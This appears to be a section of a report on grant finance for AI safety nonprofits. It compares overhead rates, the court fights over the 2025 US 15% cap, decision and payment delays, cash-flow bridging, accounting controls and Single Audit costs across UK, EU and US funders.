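UK AISI and ARIA both pay 100% of eligible costs, but how much overhead is eligible depends on the option an applicant chooses. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets applicants claim nothing, claim 20% of labor costs, or calculate a figure for AISI to review. ARIA (2026) lets them claim 25% of labor costs plus 5% of other costs, use a rate based on their own accounts, or apply full economic costing, a detailed method that British universities use. Horizon Europe pays overhead at a flat 25% of most direct costs, excluding subcontracting.

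The table assumes that $480,000 of the project's direct costs are labor, that the other $120,000 is computing and travel, and that the whole $600,000 counts toward the US and EU bases.

| Scheme | Overhead repaid | Left for the nonprofit to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH de minimis rate, 10% | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| General US de minimis rate, 15% | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| AISI, 20% of labor | $96,000 | $104,000 |
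| ARIA, 25% of labor and 5% of the rest | $126,000 | $74,000 |
| Horizon Europe, 25% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Calculated or negotiated rate, accepted in full at 33% | $200,000 | $0 |

The earlier estimate that an Alignment Project award of about £597,000 could cover the whole project therefore depends on the calculated option. Under the 20% option, the award would be about £519,000. AISI says it can process a successful application much faster under the 20% option because it needs no further documents. But $104,000 is a lot to give up for faster processing, so a nonprofit with decent accounts should calculate its own shared costs. AISI may reduce that figure, since it accepts only shared costs that support the project.

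Formulas based on labor repay less overhead on projects with large computing bills. If half of the $600,000 went to computing and other non-labor costs, AISI's 20% option would repay $60,000 and ARIA's standard formula would repay $90,000. It is partly fair for these projects to receive less, because a project with fewer people probably uses less office space and management time.

ARIA pays no profit on grants, but it can agree to a margin of up to 10% on research contracts. A 10% margin on the $726,000 ARIA would pay under its standard formula would give the nonprofit about $73,000 more, almost exactly its shortfall. The nonprofit would have to justify the margin and couldn't use it to recover costs that ARIA has ruled out.

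### Who pays the difference

Private foundations are often no more generous with overhead than the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH pointed out in 2025 that many foundations pay universities overhead rates of 15% or less. But foundations and federal agencies classify costs differently, so a foundation with a 15% rate may also pay for some items that a federal agency would count as overhead.

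For an AI safety nonprofit, a donor's stated overhead rate may matter less than whether the donation is restricted. A group can spend an unrestricted gift on rent or an accountant without calculating a rate. But if its main donor pays only for named projects, the nonprofit should ask whether that donor will cover the overhead a government grant doesn't repay before applying for one.

How much cash the nonprofit needs depends on whether the grant pays for existing work. If the same ten people carry on in the same office, the shared costs stay at $500,000, and the government's $90,000 helps pay bills that donors already cover. But the main donor may assume the grant covers the project's full cost and give $800,000 less. The nonprofit would then be $110,000 short, which is more than a fifth of its reserve.

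If the grant pays for new staff, shared costs will rise, but perhaps not by the full $200,000. A group with empty desks and a finance manager who has spare time might add three researchers for an extra $120,000 in shared costs, leaving a gap of $30,000. A group that has to rent a second office could easily face the full shortfall.

### Charging shared costs directly

The nonprofit can narrow the gap by moving some items out of overhead and into the project budget. The US rules have no fixed list of shared costs. If a cost benefits several projects and the nonprofit can measure each project's share without undue effort, it can charge each project its share. Nonprofits that do this have few indirect costs left and often use the de minimis rate for the rest, according to Redstone GCI, a consultancy on government awards.

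Suppose $50,000 of the project's $200,000 in shared costs is rent, which the nonprofit can divide by desk, and another $30,000 is for data systems and computer security, which it can divide by use. It charges both directly:

1. Direct costs rise from $600,000 to $680,000.
2. The US base rises only to $630,000, because it excludes rent.
3. Overhead at 15% comes to $94,500.
4. The remaining shared costs are $120,000, so the shortfall is $25,500 instead of $110,000.

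The total request rises from $690,000 to $774,500. If the award is capped below that, the nonprofit would have to cut research to cover the rent.

The main limit is that a nonprofit has to treat each kind of cost the same way across its projects. If it charges rent directly to a federal grant, it can't treat the same kind of rent as overhead on its other projects. It has to divide the rent among all of them, including those that donors fund, and some donors may not like seeing rent in their budgets.

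Administrative salaries are harder to charge directly to a grant. An agency will normally treat them as overhead unless the work is integral to the award, the nonprofit can identify the people who do it, and their pay isn't also recovered through the overhead rate. A project manager who spends half the week on the grant could qualify. The executive director and the bookkeeper normally would not, because they serve the whole organization. Fresno State warns its staff that charging 5% or 10% of each administrator's salary weakens the claim that any of them is integral, and notes that some large universities require at least 20% of a person's time. A nonprofit would also need records to support the share of each salary it charges.

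The 15% rate can also bring in more than the nonprofit's overhead. If the nonprofit charged $150,000 of the $200,000 directly, only $50,000 would remain as overhead, but 15% of the base would be at least $90,000. Recipients can't normally keep a profit from a federal grant, so the nonprofit should then choose a lower rate, which the rules allow.

British and EU funders separate direct costs from overhead in similar ways. AISI accepts project managers as direct staff if they directly support the research, and counts other back-office staff as overhead. ARIA may approve rent as a direct cost for space that only the project uses, but not ordinary rent, utilities or subscriptions. For Horizon Europe projects, UKRI's *Supplementary HE Guarantee Cost Eligibility Guidance* (2025) allows a secure room as a direct cost if the project needs one, but the flat rate has to cover the organization's normal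 security. The secure-room rule could help a group that must lock away tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The attempt to cap US rates at 15%

In 2025, four US agencies tried to replace higher negotiated overhead rates with a 15% cap. The dates and terms for the Energy Department come from the website of Granted AI, a grant-software company.

| Agency | Announced | Who the cap covered | Result in court |
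| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | February 7, 2025 | All new grants, and universities' existing grants | Permanent injunction, April 4, 2025 |
| Energy Department | April 11, 2025 | Universities, then nonprofits and companies from May | Injunction |
| NSF | May 2, 2025 | New awards to universities | Struck down, June 20, 2025 |
| Defense Department | June 12, 2025 | Universities | Preliminary injunction, July 18, 2025 |

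NIH acted first and went furthest, since its cap would have cut payments on grants that universities had already won. It also had the weakest legal position, because Congress had rejected a 10% limit for NIH that the first Trump administration proposed in its 2018 budget, and has since used each year's spending law to forbid changes to NIH's overhead system. On January 5, 2026, the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the injunction. The three judges agreed that the cap violated both the spending law and NIH's own regulations, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.

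The administration let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass in April 2026 and dropped its appeals in the other three cases. It gave no public reason.

Congress also extended the protection to other agencies. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a collection by an association of public universities, reproduces the new laws. NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, must apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal year 2024. Similar language covers the Energy and Defense departments. A separate defense law specifically names nonprofits and bars the Pentagon from changing their rates until it has developed an alternative that lowers rates while still paying for legitimate costs.

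NSF kept a clause in new university awards that would have revived its cap if a court allowed it. It removed the clause and formally withdrew the policy on September 1 (NSF, 2026).

Congress must renew some of this protection every year. By August, a House committee had approved the same language for NSF, NASA, Commerce and Energy in fiscal year 2027, but the full House had not yet voted on it. In its budget for that year, the administration again asked for a 15% cap at NIH and an end to the ban on changes there. An organization that relies on a high negotiated rate should therefore check the current spending law before it signs a long lease.

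The cap would have cost the hypothetical nonprofit almost nothing, because it would have received 15% either way and the NSF and Defense versions didn't cover nonprofits. The cap threatened established nonprofit research institutes with higher negotiated rates, mainly through their NIH and Energy Department grants. A small group might still have suffered indirectly, because a university that recovers less overhead has less reason to administer a subaward.

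Small groups could, in principle, have gained. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that most universities would have lost 15% to 20% of their yearly NIH funding. If NIH had spent all of that on more grants of the same kind, it could have funded roughly 18% to 25% more. But the administration also proposed cutting NSF's budget by 54% for fiscal year 2027, so savings on overhead might well not have gone back into research.

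A low rate may also become an advantage in competing for grants. A grant rule the White House proposed in 2026 would not change rate negotiations but would favor institutions with lower rates when all else is equal, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.

### The case for a cap, and the universities' alternative

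The administration argued that taxpayers' money should go to science rather than administrative costs. It estimated that the NIH cap could save up to $4 billion a year (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*). NSF's *Implementation of Standard 15% Indirect Cost Rate* (2025) added that a single rate would remove the need for individual negotiations. Some critics of the present system also think that universities have too little reason to control costs they can pass on to the government, and that outsiders can't easily see what the money buys.

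Universities reply that overhead pays for research too, including the computing clusters, clean rooms and hazardous waste disposal that a laboratory needs even if no single project can pay for them. They feared that a cap would lead to layoffs and closed laboratories. They also reject the comparison with foundations, which classify costs differently and pay for much less of the work. Nonprofit funders, including foundations, supplied 8.4% of US basic research funding in 2022, compared with 39.6% from the federal government.

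The universities are right that 15% is too low for many organizations. Even the hypothetical nonprofit, which has no laboratory, has a true rate of 33%. It can accept 15% on one grant because donors pay for the rest, but no donor could do that for the whole American university system. The complaint about transparency is stronger, and Congress agreed that the system had "room for improvement" when it blocked the caps.

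A group of research associations has proposed replacing negotiated overhead rates with the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*, describes how the model would divide today's overhead into two parts. The first, "essential research performance support", covers costs that an institution can calculate for a particular project, such as facilities, information services and regulatory compliance. Most of these would appear in the budget as dollar amounts. The second, "general research operations", covers institution-wide services such as human resources and procurement, and could take up at most 15% of the total award.

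If FAIR applied to the hypothetical nonprofit, and the project's $200,000 in shared costs were split evenly between project support and general operations, the grant would repay the whole $200,000, compared with $90,000 under the de minimis rate. General operations can make up to 15% of the total award, including the general operations money itself. With $600,000 of direct costs and $100,000 of project support, that limit would be about $124,000, enough to cover the other $100,000. However, the nonprofit would have to work out its support costs for every award, which is similar to the work of charging shared costs directly.

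Congress has told agencies to discuss FAIR but has not adopted it. The associations want it in a spending law for fiscal year 2027, with a two-year transition in which the present system would continue. Even if they succeed, a nonprofit that applies for a federal grant in the next year should budget for 15%.

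## Waiting for decisions and being paid in arrears

A nonprofit can easily wait eight months between applying for a government grant and receiving the first payment. It usually spends the last two or three of those months doing the work at its own expense. Private money can arrive much sooner. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant in 12 days.

### From deadline to decision

| Scheme | Planned wait for a decision | Actual wait |
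| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic Safety Grants | About 66 days | no figure |
| Alignment Project | 56 to 70 days | 162 days to the public announcement |
| Challenge Fund | Up to 210 days | no figure |
| NSF, ordinary grants | Six months or less for 75% of applicants | 395 days on average for winners at one university |
| NSF X-Labs, first topic | About four months | 147 days to the public announcement |
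| Horizon Europe | Five months | no figure |

Applications for the Alignment Project closed on September 10, 2025, and UK AISI planned to tell applicants the results between November 5 and 19. The UK government announced the 60 awards on February 19, 2026, three months after the end of that window. Winners may have heard privately before then, and UK AISI was willing to consider start dates as late as March 2026, so the delay may not have hurt everyone. But if the hypothetical nonprofit had hired a researcher to start in December, three months without the grant would have cost it about $50,000.

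The Systemic Safety Grants had a similar schedule. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives a deadline of November 26, 2024, with decisions due by the end of January. AISI planned to notify shortlisted applicants in mid-December and wanted their detailed budgets by January 9. A small group with one finance person would have been wise to draft the budget before Christmas, even though it might not be needed.

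Decisions from the Challenge Fund could take much longer. The fund took applications at any time, and the AI Security Institute allowed up to 12 weeks to assess a first application, four to six weeks to develop the full proposal with the applicant, and up to 12 more weeks to decide. A nonprofit could therefore wait 30 weeks for an answer about a project that might last only six months.

NSF aims to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The AAU, an association of research universities, reports that one member's proposals still under review had waited 207 days on average, and those selected for awards had taken 395 days. One university is weak evidence about NSF as a whole, but there are good reasons to expect delays. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 left NSF with canceled review panels and a backlog of proposals. The agency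 also had about 1,300 staff in February 2026, 35% fewer than a year earlier, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* (2026).

EU law normally gives the Commission five months after a Horizon Europe application deadline to tell applicants the result, and three more months to sign the grant agreement. For the 2025 topic on evaluating general-purpose AI, which closed on October 2, that meant results by early March 2026 and signatures by early June.

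### How a stopgap budget slows US awards

When Congress has not passed a full budget by the start of the fiscal year on October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate for a few weeks or months. The current one runs until December 11, 2026. Grants that agencies have already awarded keep paying under it, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026), but new awards slow down for three reasons:

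- Agencies cannot start programs that had no funding the year before, unless Congress makes an exception.
- Programs that normally give out most of their money early in the year have to hold it back, so that Congress can still change their budgets.
- Officials don't know their budget for the full year, so many delay calls and decisions, then rush to make awards in the second half of the year.

Some activity continues under the stopgap. NSF announced its first X-Labs selections on December 7, while the resolution was in force. But new programs are unlikely to issue a call for proposals until Congress funds them, and any forecast date is a guess. If Congress agrees on neither a budget nor another stopgap by December 11, funding will lapse, which could disrupt peer review as last year's shutdown did.

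### How each funder pays

Payment on completion is the hardest method for a small nonprofit. When the Challenge Fund began, the AI Security Institute planned to pay at the end of the project, after approving a final evaluation report. It would consider earlier part payments case by case, but these would also be in arrears. For a six-month project, 60 weeks could have passed between the first application and the end of the work, and the recipient would have waited longer to be paid.

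Three months after the launch, UK AISI responded to applicants' feedback by switching to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would "ease cash flow constraints, particularly for smaller organisations". If UK AISI paid the first claim within 30 days, the longest wait for a first payment would fall to about 43 weeks. A six-month project at the £200,000 maximum ($268,000) would need about $89,000 of the recipient's own cash at any one time, instead of the full amount.

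The Alignment Project paid grants monthly in arrears from the start. AISI would also consider one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, depending on the recipient's need. However, the UK government's *Grant Agreements* guidance tells departments to avoid paying up front unless they can fully justify it and get formal approval. A nonprofit that needs an advance should therefore ask while it is drafting the full proposal, and show officials its reserve and a monthly cash forecast.

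Under its standard agreement for Alignment Project awards, DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, pays recipients monthly in arrears. A recipient can claim only costs it has already paid in full. It submits each claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A project that started on March 1 would probably receive its first money in May. DSIT also releases no money until the Treasury has approved the grant or DSIT has waived that condition, so a recipient should check that one of these has happened before it starts work. Alignment Project awards from other funders may have different terms.

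ARIA also pays in arrears under a template for grants to individual researchers. It reimburses only eligible costs the researcher has already incurred, and can refuse a claim that is late or lacks documents (ARIA, 2024).

US rules are more generous. Under the Uniform Guidance, an agency must normally pay in advance if the recipient has adequate financial systems and written procedures for spending the money quickly. The recipient can draw only what it needs immediately, such as money for the next payroll. If it lacks those systems or procedures, the agency reimburses it instead, normally within 30 days of a proper request. If a recipient lacks working capital, the agency can give it an initial advance and then reimburse it. The same rules cover subawards, so a nonprofit working under a university has reason to ask for advances too.

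These rules may become stricter. The White House budget office has proposed requiring recipients to describe and justify the costs behind every payment request, which would lengthen delays, according to Citrin Cooperman's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Uniform Guidance*. The proposal would also abolish fixed amount awards, which pay an agreed sum without detailed cost claims. The stopgap law blocks the budget office from finalizing the rule before December 11.

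None of this applies to X-Labs, where a lab has no general right to an advance on its milestone payments. Under cost-reimbursement contracts, DARPA also pays contractors after they have billed for their costs.

Horizon Europe strains a small partner's cash flow the least of these schemes. The Commission pays a large advance near the start of the project and makes later payments after periodic reports. It holds back at least 10% of the grant until it has approved the final report. For the Berlin nonprofit with a €500,000 share, that is at least €50,000 ($57,500). The consortium has 60 days to submit the final report and the Commission then has 90 days to pay, so the nonprofit may wait five months after the project ends for this money.

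### How much cash a grant ties up

The table assumes that the hypothetical nonprofit spends its project's $800,000 evenly over 12 months, or about $67,000 a month. It also assumes that the award covers the full cost and that nobody else pays for the project in the meantime. Payment in arrears is "on time" if it arrives 30 days after the claim, milestone or final report.

| Payment method | Most cash tied up, paid on time | Most cash tied up, paid 90 days late |
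| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly advance | $0 | $200,000 |
| Monthly in arrears | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| Quarterly milestones | $267,000 | $467,000 |
| On completion | $800,000 | $800,000, for three months longer |

If the grant is paid monthly in arrears, the nonprofit pays for the first month's work, submits its claim, and pays for the second month while it waits. It is then $133,000 out of pocket, and it is out by that amount again each month until the project ends. That figure excludes any overhead the grant doesn't repay, which the nonprofit must cover itself.

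The nonprofit could not manage payment on completion without outside finance. Its $500,000 reserve would run out after seven and a half months, and it would need another $300,000 to finish. It could manage quarterly milestones if the funder pays on time, but a 90-day delay would leave only $33,000 in the reserve, enough for about six days of the whole organization's spending.

Under the DSIT terms, the nonprofit would probably have more than $133,000 tied up, because the 30 days start only when DSIT approves a claim. If preparing and approving each claim took a month, the total would be $200,000, even if DSIT met its deadline.

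Slow payment also weakens the protection the grant was meant to provide. The earlier estimate that the reserve would last seven and a half months after the main donor left did not include the payment lag. The award in that example reimburses $50,000 a month, so with two months outstanding, the nonprofit would have $400,000 in cash, enough for six months. If payments were running 90 days late, it would have only $250,000, enough for less than four months, which is slightly less time than it would have lasted with no grant. It would run out of cash while the government still owed it $250,000.

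### How often governments pay late

The best survey evidence comes from American charities that provide services such as food pantries and job training. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (2025) describes a nationally representative survey of 2,737 of these charities by the Urban Institute and its academic partners. About a third had some disruption to their government funding in the first half of 2025. Levey's *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* reports that 27% had a delay, pause or freeze, 21% lost at least some funding, and 6% received a stop-work order.

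The 27% figure combines late payments with deliberate freezes, and Giving Compass notes that the survey did not record whether the money was federal, state or local. The first half of 2025 was also unusually turbulent. A nonprofit therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely NSF is to pay a valid claim late in an ordinary year, but the survey does show that delays are common enough to plan for.

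Nonprofits in New York City face significant payment delays compared with the rest of the country, according to Nonprofit Finance Fund's *NYC Nonprofits are Enduring Under Strain of Funding Pullbacks* (2025). The city was late registering more than 90% of its 2024 human services contracts with nonprofits. At most city agencies, the first payment came an average of six and a half months after the contract started. On the hypothetical project, a wait that long would use up $433,000 of the $500,000 reserve.

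Of the city's nonprofits that answered the Nonprofit Finance Fund survey, 45% coped by taking on debt, 29% by drawing on savings, 29% by paying their suppliers late, and 12% by pausing or cutting services. Paying suppliers late would not help much under the DSIT agreement, since the nonprofit can't claim a cost until it has paid it. An AI safety group also spends most of its money on salaries, which it can't put off.

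City service contracts are only loosely comparable to research grants, which go through different offices. They are most useful as a warning that a missing signature or registration can delay everything before the first payment.

### Ways to cover the gap

The cheapest remedy is to send claims promptly. Nonprofit Brief advises recipients of US grants to request money as costs arise instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. Claiming quarterly instead of monthly would double the hypothetical nonprofit's tied-up cash from $133,000 to $267,000.

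A line of credit lets a nonprofit borrow when a grant payment is late and repay the loan when the payment arrives. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, borrowing $133,000 for a year would cost about $11,000. US and EU rules don't let recipients charge that interest to the grant, so donors would have to pay it. A bank may be reluctant to lend to a group that gets 70% of its income from one donor, although a signed government award should help. The nonprofit should arrange the credit before it needs it, because a bank will be even less willing to lend once payroll is at risk.

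A philanthropic funder could instead provide a bridge grant, which the nonprofit returns when the government pays. This would cost the donor little if the government paid, and some AI safety donors can decide within weeks. But the nonprofit may end up asking the donor it was trying to depend on less. It would do better to get a written commitment before the project starts, ideally from a different donor. UK recipients should also declare the bridge grant to DSIT, because under its agreement undeclared money for the same purpose counts as duplicate funding.

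A host organization can cover the delay if it pays the researchers each month and waits for the government to reimburse it. A large university can absorb $133,000 much more easily than a ten-person group can, though the AAU reports that many of its member universities' bridge funds are running out. But the host may pay its partners only after the funder has paid it, which would make the nonprofit's wait longer. A nonprofit joining someone else's grant should therefore get a payment deadline in its agreement with the host that applies whether or not the government has paid.

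## Accounting rules, audits and reports

A nonprofit that takes a government grant may have to prove, several years later, how it spent the money. The US rules are the most detailed, and a second federal award can subject a small group to a yearly audit costing tens of thousands of dollars. The US rules described here come from the Uniform Guidance as amended in October 2024, which a stopgap law keeps in force for now, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

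### Written controls and time records

According to eCFR's *Post Federal Award Requirements*, a recipient needs written procedures for handling federal payments, deciding which costs a grant can cover, and buying goods and services. It also needs written standards on conflicts of interest. It must track each award separately in its accounts, compare spending with the budget, and link every entry to a source document such as an invoice. It doesn't need a separate bank account for the grant.

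The recipient must also have internal controls, which are checks to catch mistakes and fraud. Graduate School USA's *Strengthening Compliance* advises that no single employee should control every stage of a transaction, which is difficult for a group with one finance person. In the hypothetical nonprofit, a project manager could approve each invoice, the finance person pay it, and the board treasurer check the bank statement every month.

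Pay is usually the largest cost of a research project, so time records deserve the most care. eCFR's *Compensation—personal services* requires records that reflect the work people actually did and cover all of an employee's paid work, including work that donors fund. Percentages of time are generally enough, but the nonprofit must also record the daily hours of staff entitled to overtime pay.

If the budget assigns half of a researcher's time to the grant, the nonprofit can charge half of the researcher's pay to it at first, but it must later compare that share with the time the researcher actually spent on the grant and correct any difference. It can ignore differences that last only a month or two if the split is reasonable over a longer period. AI safety groups could easily get this wrong, because a major model release can pull researchers off their planned projects for weeks.

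### Which costs a grant can pay

A federal grant can pay only for costs that are necessary for the project and reasonable in amount. Some costs, such as alcohol, are never allowed. The nonprofit must keep supporting documents for the costs it charges to the grant and follow the rules for shared costs described earlier.

NSF's *Information for Prospective New Awardees* lists costs that reviewers may question, including spending more than 90 days before an award, equipment bought in the award's last 90 days, and large purchases of supplies in its last 30. Late purchases can look like an attempt to use up leftover money. A nonprofit with $40,000 unspent in the final month should ask NSF for more time rather than buy laptops.

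### Purchases and equipment

A recipient can make small purchases without comparing prices if it considers the price reasonable and records why. It can set the limit for these purchases as high as $50,000, but each year it must justify any limit above the standard federal one. Larger purchases require quotes from several suppliers, and the largest require public competition.

A nonprofit that wanted $100,000 of cloud computing would need quotes. It could skip them if only one company sold what it needed, as might be the case for access to a particular developer's model. AI safety nonprofits also need to watch for conflicts of interest, because the field is small and many people in it have friends or partners at other organizations. An employee can't take part in choosing a supplier that employs their partner or is about to hire the employee.

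A nonprofit that buys servers with grant money takes on duties it wouldn't have if it rented cloud computing. It must keep an inventory of the servers and check it at least every two years. When it no longer needs a machine worth more than $10,000, the agency is normally entitled to its share of the value. If the grant paid for a $100,000 server that is now worth $40,000, the nonprofit could have to pay the agency the full $40,000 to keep it. Some awards waive this, so it's worth checking the terms before buying. While the government still has an interest in the server, the nonprofit also can't use it to sell model testing for less than a private company would charge, unless a statute allows it.

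### Subawards

If the nonprofit gives part of its grant to another organization, it becomes responsible for monitoring that organization. NSF must approve the recipient by name. The nonprofit has to check that the government hasn't barred the recipient from federal money, assess the risk of fraud or rule-breaking, review the recipient's reports, and make sure the recipient fixes any problems. For a ten-person group, this is a good reason to hire an individual consultant or buy a service instead, where the work allows it.

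The same duties affect a nonprofit that receives a subaward from a university. The university should consider the nonprofit's experience with similar awards and the results of past audits, and a newcomer has neither. The university may then impose extra conditions or make site visits. It can also hire an accountant to do a limited check of a nonprofit too small for a Single Audit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the university must arrange and pay for that check but can charge the cost to the federal award.

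With the agency's written approval, a university can instead offer a fixed amount subaward of up to $500,000. The $300,000 subaward discussed earlier would fit under that limit, and the nonprofit would avoid much of the cost reporting.

### Financial and technical reports

Federal recipients report on both their spending and their research. An agency can't normally ask for either report more than four times a year.

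| Report | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Quarterly or half-yearly report | 30 days after the period |
| Yearly report | 90 days after the period |
| Final report from a direct recipient | 120 days after the project ends |
| Final report from a subaward recipient | 90 days after the project ends |
| Single Audit | Nine months after the fiscal year, or 30 days after the auditor's report if that is earlier |

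The technical report compares the project's results with its goals and explains why the team missed any of them. The nonprofit must tell the agency about serious problems when they arise. It has to keep its records for three years after the final financial report, or longer if an audit or legal claim is still open. Federal officials can inspect those records and interview staff about them.

### The Single Audit

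A nonprofit needs a Single Audit for any fiscal year in which it spends $1 million or more of federal award money. The threshold was $750,000 for fiscal years that started before October 1, 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. Subawards and cost-reimbursement contracts with the government count toward the total, but British and EU grants don't.

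The spending counts when the work happens, so a nonprofit can't stay under the threshold by paying a December bill in January.

eCFR's *Audit Requirements* sets out what the auditor does:

1. The auditor checks the financial statements of the whole organization, including money from donors.
2. The auditor checks a schedule listing the federal money the organization spent.
3. For the main federal programs, the auditor tests whether the internal controls work.
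4. The auditor also tests transactions in those programs, such as salary charges and purchases, against the rules.

Research awards normally count together as one program, so an auditor would examine both awards in the example below. An organization can qualify for lighter testing only after two years of clean Single Audits.

A nonprofit whose federal money all comes from one agency may qualify for a simpler audit. If the agency agrees in advance, the auditor can examine only the research program instead of the whole organization. A nonprofit with two NSF grants could qualify, unless it also had a DARPA grant.

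### When an auditor questions a cost

The auditor must report a finding if the questioned costs in a major program exceed $25,000 for one type of requirement. The auditor must also report serious weaknesses in the nonprofit's controls, even if no money is missing. The nonprofit then writes a plan that names the person responsible for fixing the problem and the completion date. If it disagrees with the auditor, it explains why.

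After the Federal Audit Clearinghouse accepts the audit, the funding agency, or the university for a subaward, has six months to decide whether to uphold an audit finding and whether the nonprofit must repay anything. The audit report is public, so donors and future partners can read it.

Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit charges a grant $300,000 for the full pay of three researchers who spent a fifth of their time on a donor's project. It has overcharged the grant by $60,000 in pay and, at the 15% overhead rate, another $9,000 in overhead, so it owes the federal government $69,000. The nonprofit would probably have to take this from its $500,000 reserve, since donors' restricted gifts are for other purposes. The reserve would fall by 14%, which is equal to nearly two weeks of the organization's spending.

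The demand for repayment could also come late. If the nonprofit's fiscal year ends in December, the agency might not rule on a salary the nonprofit charged to the grant in January until 26 months later. Even after an award closes, the agency can disallow costs for as long as the nonprofit has to keep its records.

Honest mistakes don't usually end a nonprofit's federal funding. Agencies are supposed to encourage recipients to correct problems promptly and offer appropriate relief to those that fix them. For serious or repeated violations, agencies can withhold payments, end the award, or seek to bar the organization from receiving federal money.

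### What one award and two awards cost to administer

At the 15% overhead rate, an award that covers $600,000 of direct costs totals $690,000. If the hypothetical nonprofit spends one such award in a fiscal year, it stays $310,000 below the $1 million audit threshold. Spending a second award of the same size that year would bring its federal spending to $1.38 million, which is above the threshold.

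Auditors have no standard fee for a Single Audit, so the table uses an assumed $20,000 on top of the cost of an ordinary yearly audit. The staff time is also an assumption, priced at the $800 a day used earlier.

| Yearly item | One award | Two awards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal spending | $690,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Records, purchasing and reports | $16,000 (20 days) | $25,600 (32 days) |
| Staff time for the Single Audit | $0 | $8,000 (10 days) |
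| Single Audit fee | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total administrative cost | $16,000 | $53,600 |
| Share of federal spending | 2.3% | 3.9% |

Writing the procedures and setting up the accounts might take another 15 days, or $12,000, in the first year. A group that has never had an ordinary audit would also have to pay for one.

On these figures, the second award adds $37,600 in yearly costs, and the Single Audit accounts for $28,000 of that. If the auditor charged $40,000, the second award would add $57,600. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Audit services*, a nonprofit can charge a proportionate share of a required Single Audit to its federal awards. But if the nonprofit treats the audit as overhead, the 15% rate doesn't increase to cover it. An organization below the threshold can't charge a voluntary audit to its federal awards.

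The second award is still worth having if the nonprofit wants to do the research, but a small subaward that pushes its federal spending over the threshold may not be. If the nonprofit already spent $980,000 of federal money a year, accepting another $50,000 would trigger an audit costing $28,000, more than half of the new money.

A nonprofit with two awards can avoid the audit by timing them carefully. Suppose the first award runs from January to December and the nonprofit spends each award evenly, at $57,500 a month. If the second award starts in August, the nonprofit spends $977,500 in federal funds that year and the remaining $402,500 the next, so it stays below the threshold in both years unless it wins a third award. If the second award starts in July, it spends $1,035,000 in the first year and needs an audit.

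Two simultaneous awards could also defeat the purpose of seeking government money. Together they equal 69% of the nonprofit's current spending, almost exactly the share its main donor supplies, so if they replaced that donor's money, the nonprofit would depend on the US government instead.

### British and European requirements

UK AISI keeps in closer contact with recipients than a US agency has to. AISI says reporting typically includes monthly calls with a research sponsor (a staff member who follows the project) and financial and other measures agreed in advance. It pays the monthly claims only if the recipient also submits milestone reports. Payroll costs need a full audit trail, so the time records the nonprofit keeps for a US grant should be useful here too. At the end, the recipient sends a report on its findings and deliverables, with any financial and impact assessments the funder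 requires.

A project that cannot be completed is riskier under AISI's terms than under a US grant. AISI's terms allow the funder to ask for part of the money back after a formal review, unless the recipient has valid reasons for not finishing. A US agency normally disallows costs because they broke the rules, not because an experiment failed. A nonprofit with a speculative project should therefore ask AISI whether a negative result counts as completing the work.

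ARIA pays for costs that are necessary, good value, clearly justified and consistent with the project's aims. It normally allows up to £200 a night for a hotel in London and up to £30 for dinner. Recipients who can't find a room within the limit during a busy period need evidence, such as screenshots of three other quotes. Unlike US agencies, ARIA will pay for alcohol, up to two drinks per person.

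Some of ARIA's exclusions matter more to a new international group. ARIA won't normally pay staff bonuses, relocation expenses or the cost of setting up a new organization. It also doesn't pay for work done before the project's official start date, and it must approve every subcontractor in advance.

Horizon Europe has two different systems. In a project that repays actual costs, each partner declares its spending at the end of every reporting period, and staff normally sign monthly declarations of the days they worked. A partner that claims €430,000 or more over the whole project also needs an independent accountant's certificate. The Berlin nonprofit, with its €500,000 share, would need one but could claim the fee.

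Under a lump-sum grant, the same nonprofit would need no certificate, and the Commission would not audit its actual spending on the project. The nonprofit should still keep research data, drafts and meeting records to show that it completed its work packages. For a group with one finance person, this is probably the easiest system described here.

### Whether the burden is justified

The best-known evidence on the burden comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US agencies and research institutions that tries to simplify grant administration. In its 2018 survey, more than 11,000 researchers estimated that an average of 44% of their time on federally funded projects went to meeting requirements instead of doing research. The figure was 42% in both 2005 and 2012.

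That number includes time spent on proposals, reports and other administration, so it doesn't show how much time the accounting rules take. It also relies on the memories of university researchers, whose administrators handle much of the financial work. In a ten-person nonprofit, researchers might have fewer internal forms to fill in, but the director could end up doing work that a university would give to a grants office. Although the survey is good evidence that researchers find the system burdensome, a nonprofit couldn't reliably base its budget on it.

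A 2008 settlement shows why the government asks for so much evidence. Yale University agreed to pay $7.6 million to settle federal claims about its research grants. The government alleged that some researchers had charged all of their summer pay to grants while spending much of that time on other work, and that some had moved unrelated costs onto expiring grants to use up the remaining money. A settlement is not a court finding, but time records and checks on late spending are meant to catch these problems. An agency could not have found them by reading the technical reports, because the research itself may have been good.

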